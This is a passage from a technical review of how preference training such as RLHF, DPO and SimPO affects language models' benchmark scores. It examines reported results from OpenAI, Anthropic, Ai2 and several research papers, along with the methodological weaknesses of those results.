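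Ouyang and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by looking at SQuADv2 and DROP, so recovery on these two tests is weaker evidence than it seems. On QuAC, a better check, PPO-ptx came within a point of GPT-3 without examples in the prompt and beat it with them. It also beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag in both settings, so the remedy seems to have worked beyond the tests used to tune it. However, PPO-ptx did worse than PPO on TruthfulQA. In a plain question-and-answer format, the share of answers that were both true and informative was 25% for GPT-3, 75% for PPO and 69% for PPO-ptx.

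### Model size

Anthropic reported a much more favourable result the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and compared them with plain pretrained models. They averaged accuracy over MMLU, LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TriviaQA and the two ARC sets. The small models did considerably worse after RLHF. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, RLHF raised the zero-shot average and left the few-shot average about the same. TriviaQA was the only test on which these larger models did not improve. The team gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models.

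Bai and colleagues favour the explanation that larger models may be able to learn new behaviour with less damage to old skills, and they point to earlier research in which larger models forgot less. But they also caution that almost all the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model may have been a poor judge of responses from a model a hundred times smaller. Before RLHF, the team had also trained models of every size to imitate the predictions of a 52-billion-parameter model that had sample conversations in its prompt. In related experiments, training was less stable for small models, and the team had to cut some runs short. The small models may therefore have done worse because the procedure was designed around a large one. Separating the two explanations would require feedback on each model's own responses.

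RLHF may have raised the large models' zero-shot scores by making them better at following the prompt format without examples, rather than by improving their understanding. Anthropic's multiple-choice prompts listed the answer options, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Worked examples show a pretrained model how to follow this format, which would explain why the RLHF models' advantage disappeared in few-shot testing.

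Anthropic's and OpenAI's results are compatible, since the two companies used mostly different tests. OpenAI found the largest losses on SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC, and needed pretraining text to fix the problem. Anthropic mixed no pretraining text into its reinforcement learning and used a KL coefficient of only 0.001, which Bai and colleagues suspect had little effect. But its seven tests include nothing like those three, so they don't show whether it avoided the same losses. HellaSwag is the only test in both sets of results, and OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter PPO model also stayed close to its SFT model there. RLHF may leave knowledge and multiple-choice reasoning largely intact in big models while making them worse at giving short, exact answers about a passage.

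### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI ran a broader comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, using the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams. The exams included American college entrance and Advanced Placement (AP) exams, two mathematics competitions and three sommelier exams. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the model's ability, though it made the model's confidence in its answers less reliable.

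The average was stable, but scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13, with large changes in both directions. The SAT Writing score fell from 90.9% to 84.1%, and the AP Microeconomics score from 90.0% to 76.7%. The score on a chemistry olympiad exam rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, and the AP Chemistry score from 58.3% to 71.7%.

Most of these exams are short, so a few answers can change a score by several percentage points. After training, the model got three fewer of the 44 SAT Writing questions right and four fewer of the 30 in AP Microeconomics. Scores could also vary slightly between runs of the same model, because OpenAI had it write an explanation, with some randomness in the wording, before choosing an answer. The drop on the medical self-assessment exam, from 77.9% to 74.7%, deserves more attention because that exam has 1,080 questions and the model got about 35 fewer right. OpenAI's average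 gives this exam the same weight as a competition with 25 questions. Counting every question equally would turn the average gain of 0.3 points into a loss of about 0.2.

GPT-4 did not generally do worse after RLHF on the exams with the most reading. It got one fewer question right on SAT Reading, two fewer on AP English Language, one more on GRE Verbal, three more on AP English Literature and five more on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Overall, it got six more of the 292 questions right.

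The comparison has two limits. OpenAI put worked examples in the prompts, which is the setting in which InstructGPT's SFT model had shown no loss on DROP. The questions were also multiple choice, so the models did not have to word their own answers. OpenAI considered comparing the two models on written answers but found it hard to do fairly, because its method probably favoured the model that had learned to follow instructions. A developer in this position has no neutral way to test whether the trained model still produces the right answer, though it can test whether the model still recognises it.

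### Tülu 3 and the tests set aside

More recent open projects publish scores by stage along with the models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Meta's Llama 3.1 pretrained models. Ai2 applied SFT, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model receives a fixed reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct. The results include the SFT model from which DPO started, so the effect of the preference step is easier to see than for InstructGPT. The scores by stage do not include the raw Llama models, so readers cannot use them to measure any loss from SFT.

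| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B final | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| BigBench-Hard | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 82.6 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Safety average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

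DPO raised the average over all the team's tests by about four points for both model sizes. However, the larger model lost three points on DROP, the only test in the set that involves reading a passage, while the smaller one gained slightly. The larger model also lost two points on PopQA, a test of facts about little-known people and things, even though its MMLU score rose by more than four. The model reasoned in writing before answering MMLU questions but answered PopQA questions directly, so the MMLU gain may reflect better use of existing knowledge rather than more knowledge. Safety scores, which mostly measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, fell by more than five points for both sizes. The preference stage therefore improved many abilities while reducing safety, which is the reverse of the usual alignment tax.

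The DROP result may have more to do with format than with reading. DROP was the only one of these tests that the team ran without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's. Qwen 2.5 72B, a large chat model from Alibaba, scored 34.2 on the same version of DROP, while the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 54.4, though the larger model can surely read better. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their results to models that did not follow the layout of the worked examples or fell into repetition. If format can lower one model's score by 20 points or more, it could easily account for a three-point drop in another's.

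Developers also choose what to test, which can bias the results. A team that compares training mixtures by their MMLU scores will tend to reject those that lower them. If the final model keeps its MMLU score, that may mean only that the team searched until it found a mixture that preserved it. OpenAI's use of SQuADv2 and DROP to choose $\gamma$ was a small example of the same problem.

Lambert and colleagues dealt with this by dividing their tests into two groups. They used the development tests, which include all those in the table, to choose data, algorithms and settings, and did not look at scores on the unseen tests while building the models. Each unseen test covers a skill that also has a development test. For example, GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is paired with MMLU as a test of knowledge. The averages below use five pairs of tests, one each for knowledge, reasoning,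 mathematics, programming and following precise instructions.

| Model | Tests | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Development | 64.9 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| 8B | Unseen | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| 70B | Development | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 70B | Unseen | 41.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

The absolute scores are lower on the unseen tests because those tests are harder, but DPO improved both averages, so its benefits were not confined to the tests the team had monitored during development. Lambert and colleagues add that later training stages improved the unseen reasoning and programming scores even where the development scores had fallen. This is true in three of the four cases, but at 8 billion parameters the programming score fell from 11.5% after SFT to 9.5% after DPO and 7.4% at the end. The test has only 148 problems, so the model went from solving 17 to 11.

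As the team added more preference data, scores rose on MATH, a development test that often expects answers in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. They did not rise in the same way on DeepMind Mathematics, its counterpart among the unseen tests, which does not require LaTeX. Preference training had taught the models to use LaTeX, which helped on MATH. They also used it on DeepMind Mathematics, where it often disrupted their reasoning and prevented the scoring software from finding the answer.

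Separating out the unseen tests is less useful for reading, because none of them corresponds to DROP. The closest is AGIEval English, which averages reading sections from the LSAT and SAT with logic puzzles and mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on it rose from 56.2% to 61.8% after DPO, then fell to 59.3%. Even the direction of a small change can be uncertain. In the first set of results above, DPO raised the larger model's score on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, by 2.2 points, but in the comparison with the unseen tests, the score fell by 0.9 points between the same two stages, from 82.7 to 81.8.

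### Olmo 3 and released checkpoints

Ai2 continued this approach with its own pretrained models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, some of which write out long reasoning before they answer. The team trained these reasoning models with SFT, DPO and RLVR, and observed gains at each stage. They built the preference data partly to extend the models' reasoning beyond what SFT could achieve and to prepare the models for reinforcement learning. For the non-reasoning models, they also adjusted the length of the preferred responses to encourage brevity, which could itself help on tests that expect a short answer.

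When developers design a preference stage to raise test scores, a gain suggests that the design worked but gives little evidence about the side effects of training a model to be agreeable or safe. The choice of tests has shifted in the same direction. The main results for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cover mathematics, logic, programming, following instructions, knowledge and chat. They omit DROP, and AGIEval English is again the closest to a reading test.

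Scores for finished models cannot isolate the effect of later training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 reasoning model scored 86.4 on MMLU and 30.9 on PopQA, while its predecessor, OLMo 2, scored 77.1 and 37.2. The newer model seems to recall fewer obscure facts, but the two models differed in both pretraining and later training, and either or both could explain the difference.

Saved checkpoints are more useful, because outsiders can run any test they like on them. Ai2 released checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses such releases to follow OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 through each stage of training. OLMo 2 had DPO before reinforcement learning, while Apertus had it afterwards. With Olmo 3, researchers can also compare a reasoning model and a conversational model that began from the same pretrained model, as well as versions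 that went straight to reinforcement learning without SFT. If reading got worse after DPO in each of these sequences, the loss would be harder to attribute to the stage before it.

### What changes along with the preferences

Reports like these cover models that people use, at sizes few outside researchers could train. This is their main advantage over small experiments, since Anthropic's results show that a 13-billion-parameter model may respond to RLHF quite differently from a much smaller one. But trying alternatives is expensive at these sizes. OpenAI compared only two learning rates for its 175-billion-parameter PPO models because of the cost. Training the largest Tülu 3 model took 256 GPUs at once, which limited how many settings Ai2 could try, and the team ended the reinforcement learning early for lack of computing time. With so few training runs, a developer may not know whether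 a two-point change would recur if the training were repeated.

Preference training can also introduce new prompts. Tülu 3's DPO data included about 65,000 prompts that the SFT stage had not used, which Ai2 made by adding checkable constraints, such as a required number of words, to existing instructions. After DPO, the smaller model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such constraints, rose from 72.8% to 81.1%. The gain may have come from the comparisons between good and bad responses, the extra practice with constraints, or both.

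The same uncertainty applies to reading. Tülu 3's DPO prompts also included about 17,600 on understanding scientific literature and 12,100 from a large collection of older language tasks. Only 2.6% of the OpenAI customers' prompts that Ouyang and colleagues categorised were questions to answer from a supplied text. Tülu 3 may have kept most of its reading scores because DPO does less damage than PPO, because its larger and more varied data gave the model practice at reading, or because the team rejected mixtures that lowered DROP. A developer could separate the effect of practice from that of preferences by training a second copy of the SFT model on only the preferred responses and giving both copies the same tests.

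## Which benchmarks papers choose and what their tables show

Much of the published before-and-after evidence comes from researchers proposing a new method of preference training. They mainly want to show that the method produces better chat responses, and they often report the check for lost abilities only in an appendix. They usually use existing tests for this check. OpenAI used established language-processing datasets such as SQuADv2 and DROP for InstructGPT, while many later papers use six tests from a public ranking of open models.

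### Six tests from a leaderboard

Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of language models, in 2023. Its first version eventually used MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande and GSM8K. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems, and the model has to write out a solution. On the other five tests, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options.

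None of the six benchmarks contains questions about a passage. DROP does, but Hugging Face removed it from the set because of the scoring faults described earlier. Researchers who adopted the set after that therefore had no tests like those on which InstructGPT's scores had dropped the most.

Hugging Face replaced the six benchmarks with a harder set in mid-2024. In *Archive of the last leaderboard*, a discussion on the company's site, a user who could no longer find the old results described being "heavily reliant" on them for work. The results are still available in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, where the main data files last changed in June and July 2024. In March 2025, the site's user burtenshaw declared the whole leaderboard "completed, retired, dead".

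Papers kept using the six tests after it ended. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used all six in February, and *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) used all but GSM8K later that year.

### Why researchers keep the set

One reason is that old results remain useful. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared nine preference methods and released the trained models, so later researchers could test a new method against them without repeating the training. Pang and colleagues took most of their comparison models from this release. Yang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted-Reward Preference Optimization for Implicit Model Fusion*, copied some chat scores from Meng's team and ran the released models to get others. This convenience also keeps researchers working with old models. The 2026 results on the six tests are for Llama 3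 8B, from 2024, and Mistral 7B, from 2023.

The six tests are also cheap and easy to run. The LM Evaluation Harness already contains the questions, prompts and scoring rules. Unlike chat benchmarks, the tests don't need a strong language model to judge the responses. Pang and colleagues chose their judge for chat benchmarks partly to save money.

Pang and colleagues' argument that the tests are diverse enough for a thorough assessment is weaker. The six tests cover school and university knowledge, everyday inference, common misconceptions and arithmetic. All are in English, although the researchers list multilingual capability among the things the tests measure.

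A final reason is that the tests are not closely related to what preference training aims at. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, call the leaderboard "somewhat unrelated to the specific goals of alignment" and give this as a reason not to worry much about losses on it. But it also makes the tests better for checking side effects, because a test that closely resembled the preference data would mainly show whether the training had worked.

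It is uncertain how different the training data are from the benchmarks. These papers use UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts. Yang and colleagues note that its sources emphasise truthfulness and honesty as well as helpfulness, which makes it similar to TruthfulQA. Meng and colleagues suspect that it also contains prompts similar to those in ARC and HellaSwag.

### SimPO's results

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, changes what DPO rewards. It drops the reference model and uses the average log probability per token:

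$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Training pushes the reward of the preferred response above that of the rejected one by at least a set margin. The loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied data and the tendency of large models to retain what they learned earlier.

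The experiments started from four models. The two "base" models had gone through SFT on a public set of conversations. The two "instruct" models were chat models that Meta and Mistral had released. These may already have had preference training, so their rows may show the effect of an extra round of it. The table gives the change in percentage points after DPO and after SimPO.

| Starting model | Method | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K | Mean |
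|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | DPO | −1.6 | +3.0 | +2.8 | +12.7 | +0.4 | −6.4 | +1.8 |
| Mistral base | SimPO | −0.9 | +4.4 | +2.8 | +10.3 | +0.9 | −5.9 | +1.9 |
| Mistral instruct | DPO | +0.1 | +1.8 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Mistral instruct | SimPO | +0.1 | +3.3 | +1.2 | +1.6 | −0.3 | −5.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 base | DPO | −0.6 | +4.3 | +2.5 | +8.2 | +0.6 | −7.7 | +1.2 |
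| Llama 3 base | SimPO | −0.9 | +5.0 | +1.7 | +14.1 | +1.4 | −14.8 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3 instruct | DPO | −0.2 | +3.0 | +2.2 | +7.4 | +0.3 | −18.9 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 instruct | SimPO | −1.4 | +1.8 | −0.2 | +9.0 | −1.0 | −18.0 | −1.6 |

The original heads one column "Winograd", but the scores fit WinoGrande's 1,267 items.

The other seven methods follow a similar pattern, with more exceptions. Across all nine methods and four starting models, ARC and HellaSwag scores each rose in 28 of 36 comparisons, and TruthfulQA scores rose in 33. MMLU scores never fell by more than 2.7 points. GSM8K scores fell in 29 comparisons, but the changes varied widely. For the Mistral base model, one method cut the score from 28.1% to 4.8%, while another raised it to 42.2%.

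Chat scores rose while arithmetic scores fell. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare a model's responses to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and one version of the score corrects for length. SimPO raised the Llama 3 instruct model's length-corrected win rate from 26.0% to 44.7% but lowered its GSM8K score from 68.7% to 50.7%. The main results include the win rate but not the GSM8K score.

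Meng and colleagues suggest several causes for the arithmetic losses, including the training data, the training settings and a mismatch between the chat templates used in training and testing. They also note that preference training can widen the gap in probability between two responses without making the preferred one more probable. This may matter especially in mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution can differ by a single token.

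One of their later results supports this last explanation. Training the Llama 3 instruct model with SimPO on a revised version of its preference data lowered its GSM8K score by 13.0 points. When the team added an SFT term, which directly rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high probability, the drop shrank to 4.6 points. The term also reduced the gains on ARC and TruthfulQA by about three points each.

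The team hypothesizes that the models improved on ARC and HellaSwag because similar prompts in the preference data helped them understand the context. The prompts alone were probably not responsible, because SimPO's gain on ARC grew from 1.8 to 5.6 points with revised data that had the same prompts but responses ranked by a stronger reward model. The team also changed two training settings, so the better rankings may not explain the whole increase.

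DPO gained about as much as SimPO on both tests, although only SimPO's reward averages over length. That averaging might have given SimPO an advantage, because it makes the reward resemble the length-adjusted probabilities that many researchers use to score multiple-choice tests.

### Reading comprehension without a passage

Meng and colleagues head their summary of the ARC and HellaSwag results with the claim that reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning improve. Liu and colleagues describe the two tests the same way, but the description fits neither test well.

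ARC questions come without a passage. The model must read the question, as on every other test, but it usually gets an item wrong because it doesn't know the science or doesn't reason correctly from it. Its ARC score could improve because it recalls facts more easily, uses the answer options better or has come to favour the kind of wording that correct answers have.

HellaSwag supplies a short description for models to complete, but Chizhov and colleagues found that models can often pick the right ending without the description. A model could therefore gain two or three points without reading more closely.

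This mislabelling matters because, in InstructGPT, OpenAI's largest preference-trained model stayed close to its SFT model on HellaSwag but lost 14 points on SQuADv2. If OpenAI had run only HellaSwag and called it a reading test, it would have concluded that reading was unharmed. The gains for DPO and SimPO therefore don't show whether reading of long passages improved, stayed the same or got worse.

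### The same models in other hands

Liu and colleagues' FocalPO modifies DPO to give less weight to pairs of responses that the model ranks in the wrong order. Applied to the Mistral base model, it raised TruthfulQA by 12.0 points, ARC by 6.5 and HellaSwag by 4.6, and lowered GSM8K by 5.8. Applied to the Llama 3 instruct model, it raised TruthfulQA by 8.0 and ARC by 4.7, left HellaSwag unchanged and lowered GSM8K by 3.1. The team attributes the losses to the alignment tax, but that is a name for such losses and doesn't explain why they happen.

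Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, sorts response pairs by the gap between their quality ratings. It applies DPO to the pairs with a clear gap, then SFT to the preferred responses in the pairs that nearly tie. Both MixDPO models scored lower than their SFT models on MMLU, by at most 0.6 points, and neither scored lower on any other test. On GSM8K, MixDPO left the Mistral model's score at 38.5%, while plain DPO lowered it to 30.5%. This fits the idea that an SFT term protects arithmetic.

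Both papers report results for models that Meng's team had trained and released, so comparing the papers shows how much a measured loss depends on who runs the test. The table gives the GSM8K results for three SimPO models.

| SimPO model | Tested by | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | Meng and colleagues | 46.3 | 31.5 | −14.8 |
| Llama 3 base | Pang and colleagues | 47.5 | 51.5 | +4.0 |
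| Llama 3 instruct, revised data | Meng and colleagues | 68.7 | 55.7 | −13.0 |
| Llama 3 instruct, revised data | Liu and colleagues | 75.7 | 70.7 | −5.0 |
| Mistral base | Meng and colleagues | 28.1 | 22.2 | −5.9 |
| Mistral base | Pang and colleagues | 38.5 | 35.5 | −3.0 |
| Mistral base | Liu and colleagues | 38.8 | 31.5 | −7.3 |

For the Llama 3 base model, the two papers disagree even on whether SimPO training raised or lowered the GSM8K score. Every GSM8K score in the 2026 paper is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the team used only 200 of the test's 1,319 questions. If so, the reported gain of 4.0 points amounts to eight more correct answers. But a smaller sample is very unlikely to explain why the SimPO model scored 31.5% in one paper and 51.5% in the other. The SFT model scored about the same in both, so the two setups probably differed in how they prompted the SimPO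 model or read its answers. The template mismatch that Meng's team suspected could explain the gap.

Results on the other five tests agree much more closely. For the same Llama 3 base model, the changes reported by Meng and colleagues and Pang and colleagues differ by no more than 1.1 points on any of them. On TruthfulQA, both teams found a gain of 14.1 or 14.2 points. These tests compare the probabilities of fixed options, so the style of a model's written answers cannot affect the result. The scores themselves can still differ between papers. The SFT model got 81.4% on HellaSwag in one paper and 61.3% in the other, most likely because only one team adjusted for the length of the endings. A reader who compared the "before" score from one paper with the "after" score from the other would therefore find a large but false gain or loss.

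### What the average hides

In the SimPO results, the Llama 3 base model gains 14.1 points on TruthfulQA and loses 14.8 on GSM8K. The mean across all six tests rises by 1.1 points, but without TruthfulQA it falls by 1.5, so whether the model gained or lost ability overall depends on whether TruthfulQA is counted.

*Addition by Subtraction* is a clearer example because no single large loss complicates it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko wanted to make a model's refusals of harmful requests harder to disable. Attackers can often disable them by switching off a few of the model's internal units, or neurons. The researchers gradually removed those neurons while using DPO to teach the rest of the network to refuse. They report the change on each test separately, and the last two columns below are averages of their figures.

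| Model | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA | Mean of five | Mean without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | −1.77 | 0.00 | −2.25 | −1.50 | +9.14 | +0.72 | −1.38 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −0.37 | −3.67 | +2.32 | +3.00 | +14.26 | +3.11 | +0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −3.15 | +0.60 | −2.02 | +1.03 | +13.78 | +2.05 | −0.89 |
| Qwen-3-4B | +0.69 | −0.09 | −1.18 | −0.79 | +11.75 | +2.08 | −0.34 |

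Gemma did not improve on any test except TruthfulQA, yet its mean rises:

$$\frac{0.00+9.14-1.50-1.77-2.25}{5}=+0.72$$

Leaving out TruthfulQA gives

$$\frac{0.00-1.50-1.77-2.25}{4}=-1.38$$

A gain of 9.14 points on one test can cancel an average loss of almost 2.3 points on the other four. Without TruthfulQA, the mean change is negative for three of the four models. Khan and colleagues' method, which counts every gain as zero, would give Gemma a score of −1.10.

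Part of Gemma's loss probably comes from removing neurons rather than from preference training. When the researchers ran the same DPO training without removing any neurons, Gemma's WinoGrande score fell by 0.39 points instead of 1.50.

The choice of benchmarks in an average can also decide which method looks better. Liu and colleagues conclude that FocalPO improves on DPO's leaderboard average for both of their models. For the Llama 3 instruct model, the scores in their table average 65.8 for FocalPO and 65.5 for DPO. Without TruthfulQA, DPO leads by 67.3 to 67.0. Their printed averages are about four points higher than the means of the printed scores, possibly because the averages use length-adjusted results for ARC and HellaSwag while the columns show unadjusted ones.

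### What a TruthfulQA gain means

TruthfulQA has a large influence on these averages. The leaderboard's version gives the model a question with several true and false answers and measures how much of the probability goes to the true ones. A higher score means that the model has shifted probability away from popular misconceptions. It doesn't directly show that the model "generates more truthful responses", as Meng and colleagues put it, because the model doesn't write any responses in this test.

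They suggest that the cause is examples in the preference data that emphasise truthfulness. This is plausible for UltraFeedback, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained their models to refuse harmful requests and saw gains of 9 to 14 points. Training may make models more cautious in general. Many false answers in TruthfulQA confidently repeat a myth, while the true ones often deny it or say that nothing special happens. A cautious model would therefore tend to favour the true answers even if it had learned no new facts.

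A model that is less inclined to repeat myths is more useful, but averaging this intended benefit with tests of side effects gives a poor measure of both. Reporting TruthfulQA scores separately would avoid this.

### How large a loss is acceptable

Researchers have no agreed limit on how large a drop in score can be and still count as small. Meng and colleagues describe the change on MMLU as a "minimal decline", although the score fell 2.7 points with one method. Liu and colleagues report a decline on MMLU after both DPO and FocalPO, but with FocalPO the score fell only 0.1 points for one starting model and rose 0.4 for the other. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe most of their changes as slight, and their results include losses of 3.15 points on MMLU and 3.67 on ARC. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a loss of 3.15 points means about 440 fewer correct answers.

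No single limit on acceptable loss would suit every test. A three-point drop on MMLU is hard to attribute to chance, but on a 200-question test it is six answers, which could be chance. Researchers could state the largest loss they would accept on each test before they run it. Otherwise they call a loss "slight" when they already know the result, and readers can't tell how large a loss would have changed their conclusion.

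### One run per row

The papers report uncertainty more fully for their main results than for their checks for lost ability. Meng and colleagues give standard deviations for AlpacaEval 2 and confidence intervals for another chat benchmark, and Pang and colleagues give standard errors for AlpacaEval 2, but neither team gives error margins for the six tests. Margins based on the number of questions would cover only the choice of questions. Repeating the training with the examples in a different random order could also produce a somewhat different model, and measuring that difference would take more than one run.

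The number of rows also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 36 comparisons in *SimPO* share four starting models and one set of prompts. Later papers that find the same gain on TruthfulQA in the released models are testing identical weights, so they confirm the measurement but don't show that another training run would produce the gain. FocalPO and MixDPO involve new training runs, but they too start from Llama 3 or Mistral models and use UltraFeedback prompts. The pattern is therefore well supported for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on this kind of data, but much less so for other models or data.

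These tables also don't show whether a result comes from the method or its settings. Meng and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each method because the rate strongly affected the results. For SimPO, they chose a rate for the Llama 3 instruct model that was more than three times the one for the Mistral base model, and the drop in GSM8K score was about three times as large. The higher rate may have caused the larger drop, but the two models also differed in pretraining, earlier fine-tuning and initial arithmetic skill, and the responses in their preference data came from different sources.

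## Experiments that vary the preference training

To find what causes a loss of understanding, researchers need to change one part of the training, keep the rest the same and run the same tests on every resulting model. A few teams have run such experiments on models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to train repeatedly. They varied the amount of training, the pairs of responses, the reward and the starting model.

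### Reward rises while reading scores fall

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked test scores throughout training. They first applied SFT to OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters and public pretraining data, using conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Starting from that checkpoint, they then trained the model on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless responses.

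Their main method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is simpler than PPO. It ran for ten rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model scores the responses.
3. The software keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt.
4. The team fine-tunes the model on those responses, and the updated model starts the next round.

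As the reward rose, scores fell on SQuAD, DROP and a French-to-English translation test. Accuracy on a group of "common-sense" tests rose and then fell. The team plots these results as curves but doesn't list the scores, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size. Since each curve follows a single model with the same data and tests, the additional training is the most likely cause of the decline.

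The "common-sense" label is misleading because that group includes ARC, PIQA (a test of practical knowledge about everyday objects) and RACE, the set of school reading exams. At least one reading test was therefore in the group whose average initially rose. The common-sense tests are also all multiple choice, while the model has to write its answers for SQuAD, DROP and the translation test. BLEU, the translation metric, counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, so it penalises extra remarks much as F1 does. The early losses may therefore come partly from longer answers, though this explains the later fall in multiple-choice accuracy less well.

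### Averaging the weights before and after

Lin and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce the losses. The most successful was model averaging, which mixes the weights from before and after preference training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint, $\theta$ is the trained model and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. A weight that was 0.20 before training and 0.30 after it becomes 0.24 when $\alpha$ is 0.4. The calculation needs no further training unless the developer wants to tune $\alpha$.

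Each value of $\alpha$ produces a model with its own reward and test scores. Plotting reward against a test score gives a trade-off curve, with the starting checkpoint at one end and the fully trained model at the other. One method beats another if it keeps a higher test score at the same reward. Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and penalising changes in the model's output. All of these reduced the losses in test scores but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every case.

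Averaging also did better than the KL penalty in PPO. The team tried penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the larger ones prevented only part of the loss. Replay, which mixes pretraining text back into training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, came closest to matching averaging. It beat averaging on SQuAD and DROP but did worse on the common-sense and translation tests. The team suggests that the replayed text covered too little of what the model had learned. Even the largest replay set, at four times the 400 million tokens of alignment data, was about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens.

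In Lin and colleagues' theory, averaging helps because two models can rely on different clues to do related tasks. Their average can use both sets of clues, which are less likely to fail together. The proof covers a much simpler classifier than a language model, but the theory suggests that averaging should help most in the early layers, which handle basic features of text that many tasks share. When the team averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both the reward and the test scores improved. Using a separate $\alpha$ for each third of the network improved the trade-off further with rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. Averaging also worked on Zephyr-7B-β, which its developers had trained with DPO.

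Because averaging adds no new data, any ability it recovers must come from the starting weights. This is evidence that the later weight changes caused the losses and that the losses are partly reversible. But an averaged model probably also answers more like the starting checkpoint, so a recovered SQuAD score could reflect shorter answers as well as better reading. Averaging also may not help other models. A 2025 study that compared answers question by question found that merging weights does not reliably prevent forgetting.

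### Full DPO on two chat models

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence on the amount and type of data in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They applied DPO to two finished chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the results show the effect of an extra round of training. The data was again Anthropic's, but they trained separate models on its helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Each part has more than 42,000 pairs of responses, and they trained on each pair three times.

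The team averaged scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, IFEval and HumanEval, a programming test. Training on all the harmlessness pairs lowered Llama's average from 76.86 to 71.44 and Qwen's from 81.52 to 80.03. Llama lost 8.3 points on GSM8K, 6.4 on IFEval, 5.5 on HumanEval, 3.8 on ARC-Challenge and 3.1 on MMLU. Qwen's largest loss was 3.3 points, also on GSM8K, and its HumanEval score did not change.

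None of the five tests includes a passage to read. They show that preference training can reduce knowledge and reasoning scores, but its effect on reading comprehension might have been smaller or larger.

Llama's score fell by 5.35 points after training on the helpfulness data and by 5.42 after training on the harmlessness data. Qwen's fell by 2.31 and 1.49 points respectively. The harm therefore doesn't seem specific to teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests.

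### Which pairs do the damage

Kim and colleagues suspected that some pairs cause more forgetting than others. One feature they examined is the reference margin, which measures how strongly the starting model already favours the preferred response:

$$m_{\text{ref}}=a(y_w)-a(y_l),\qquad a(y)=\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

The margin is the preferred response's average log probability per token minus the rejected response's. When it is large and positive, the model already assigns the preferred response a much higher probability per token, so the team argues that further training changes the weights without teaching the model much. They also argue that when the margin is large and negative, training has to reverse something the model learned earlier, which takes larger changes to the weights.

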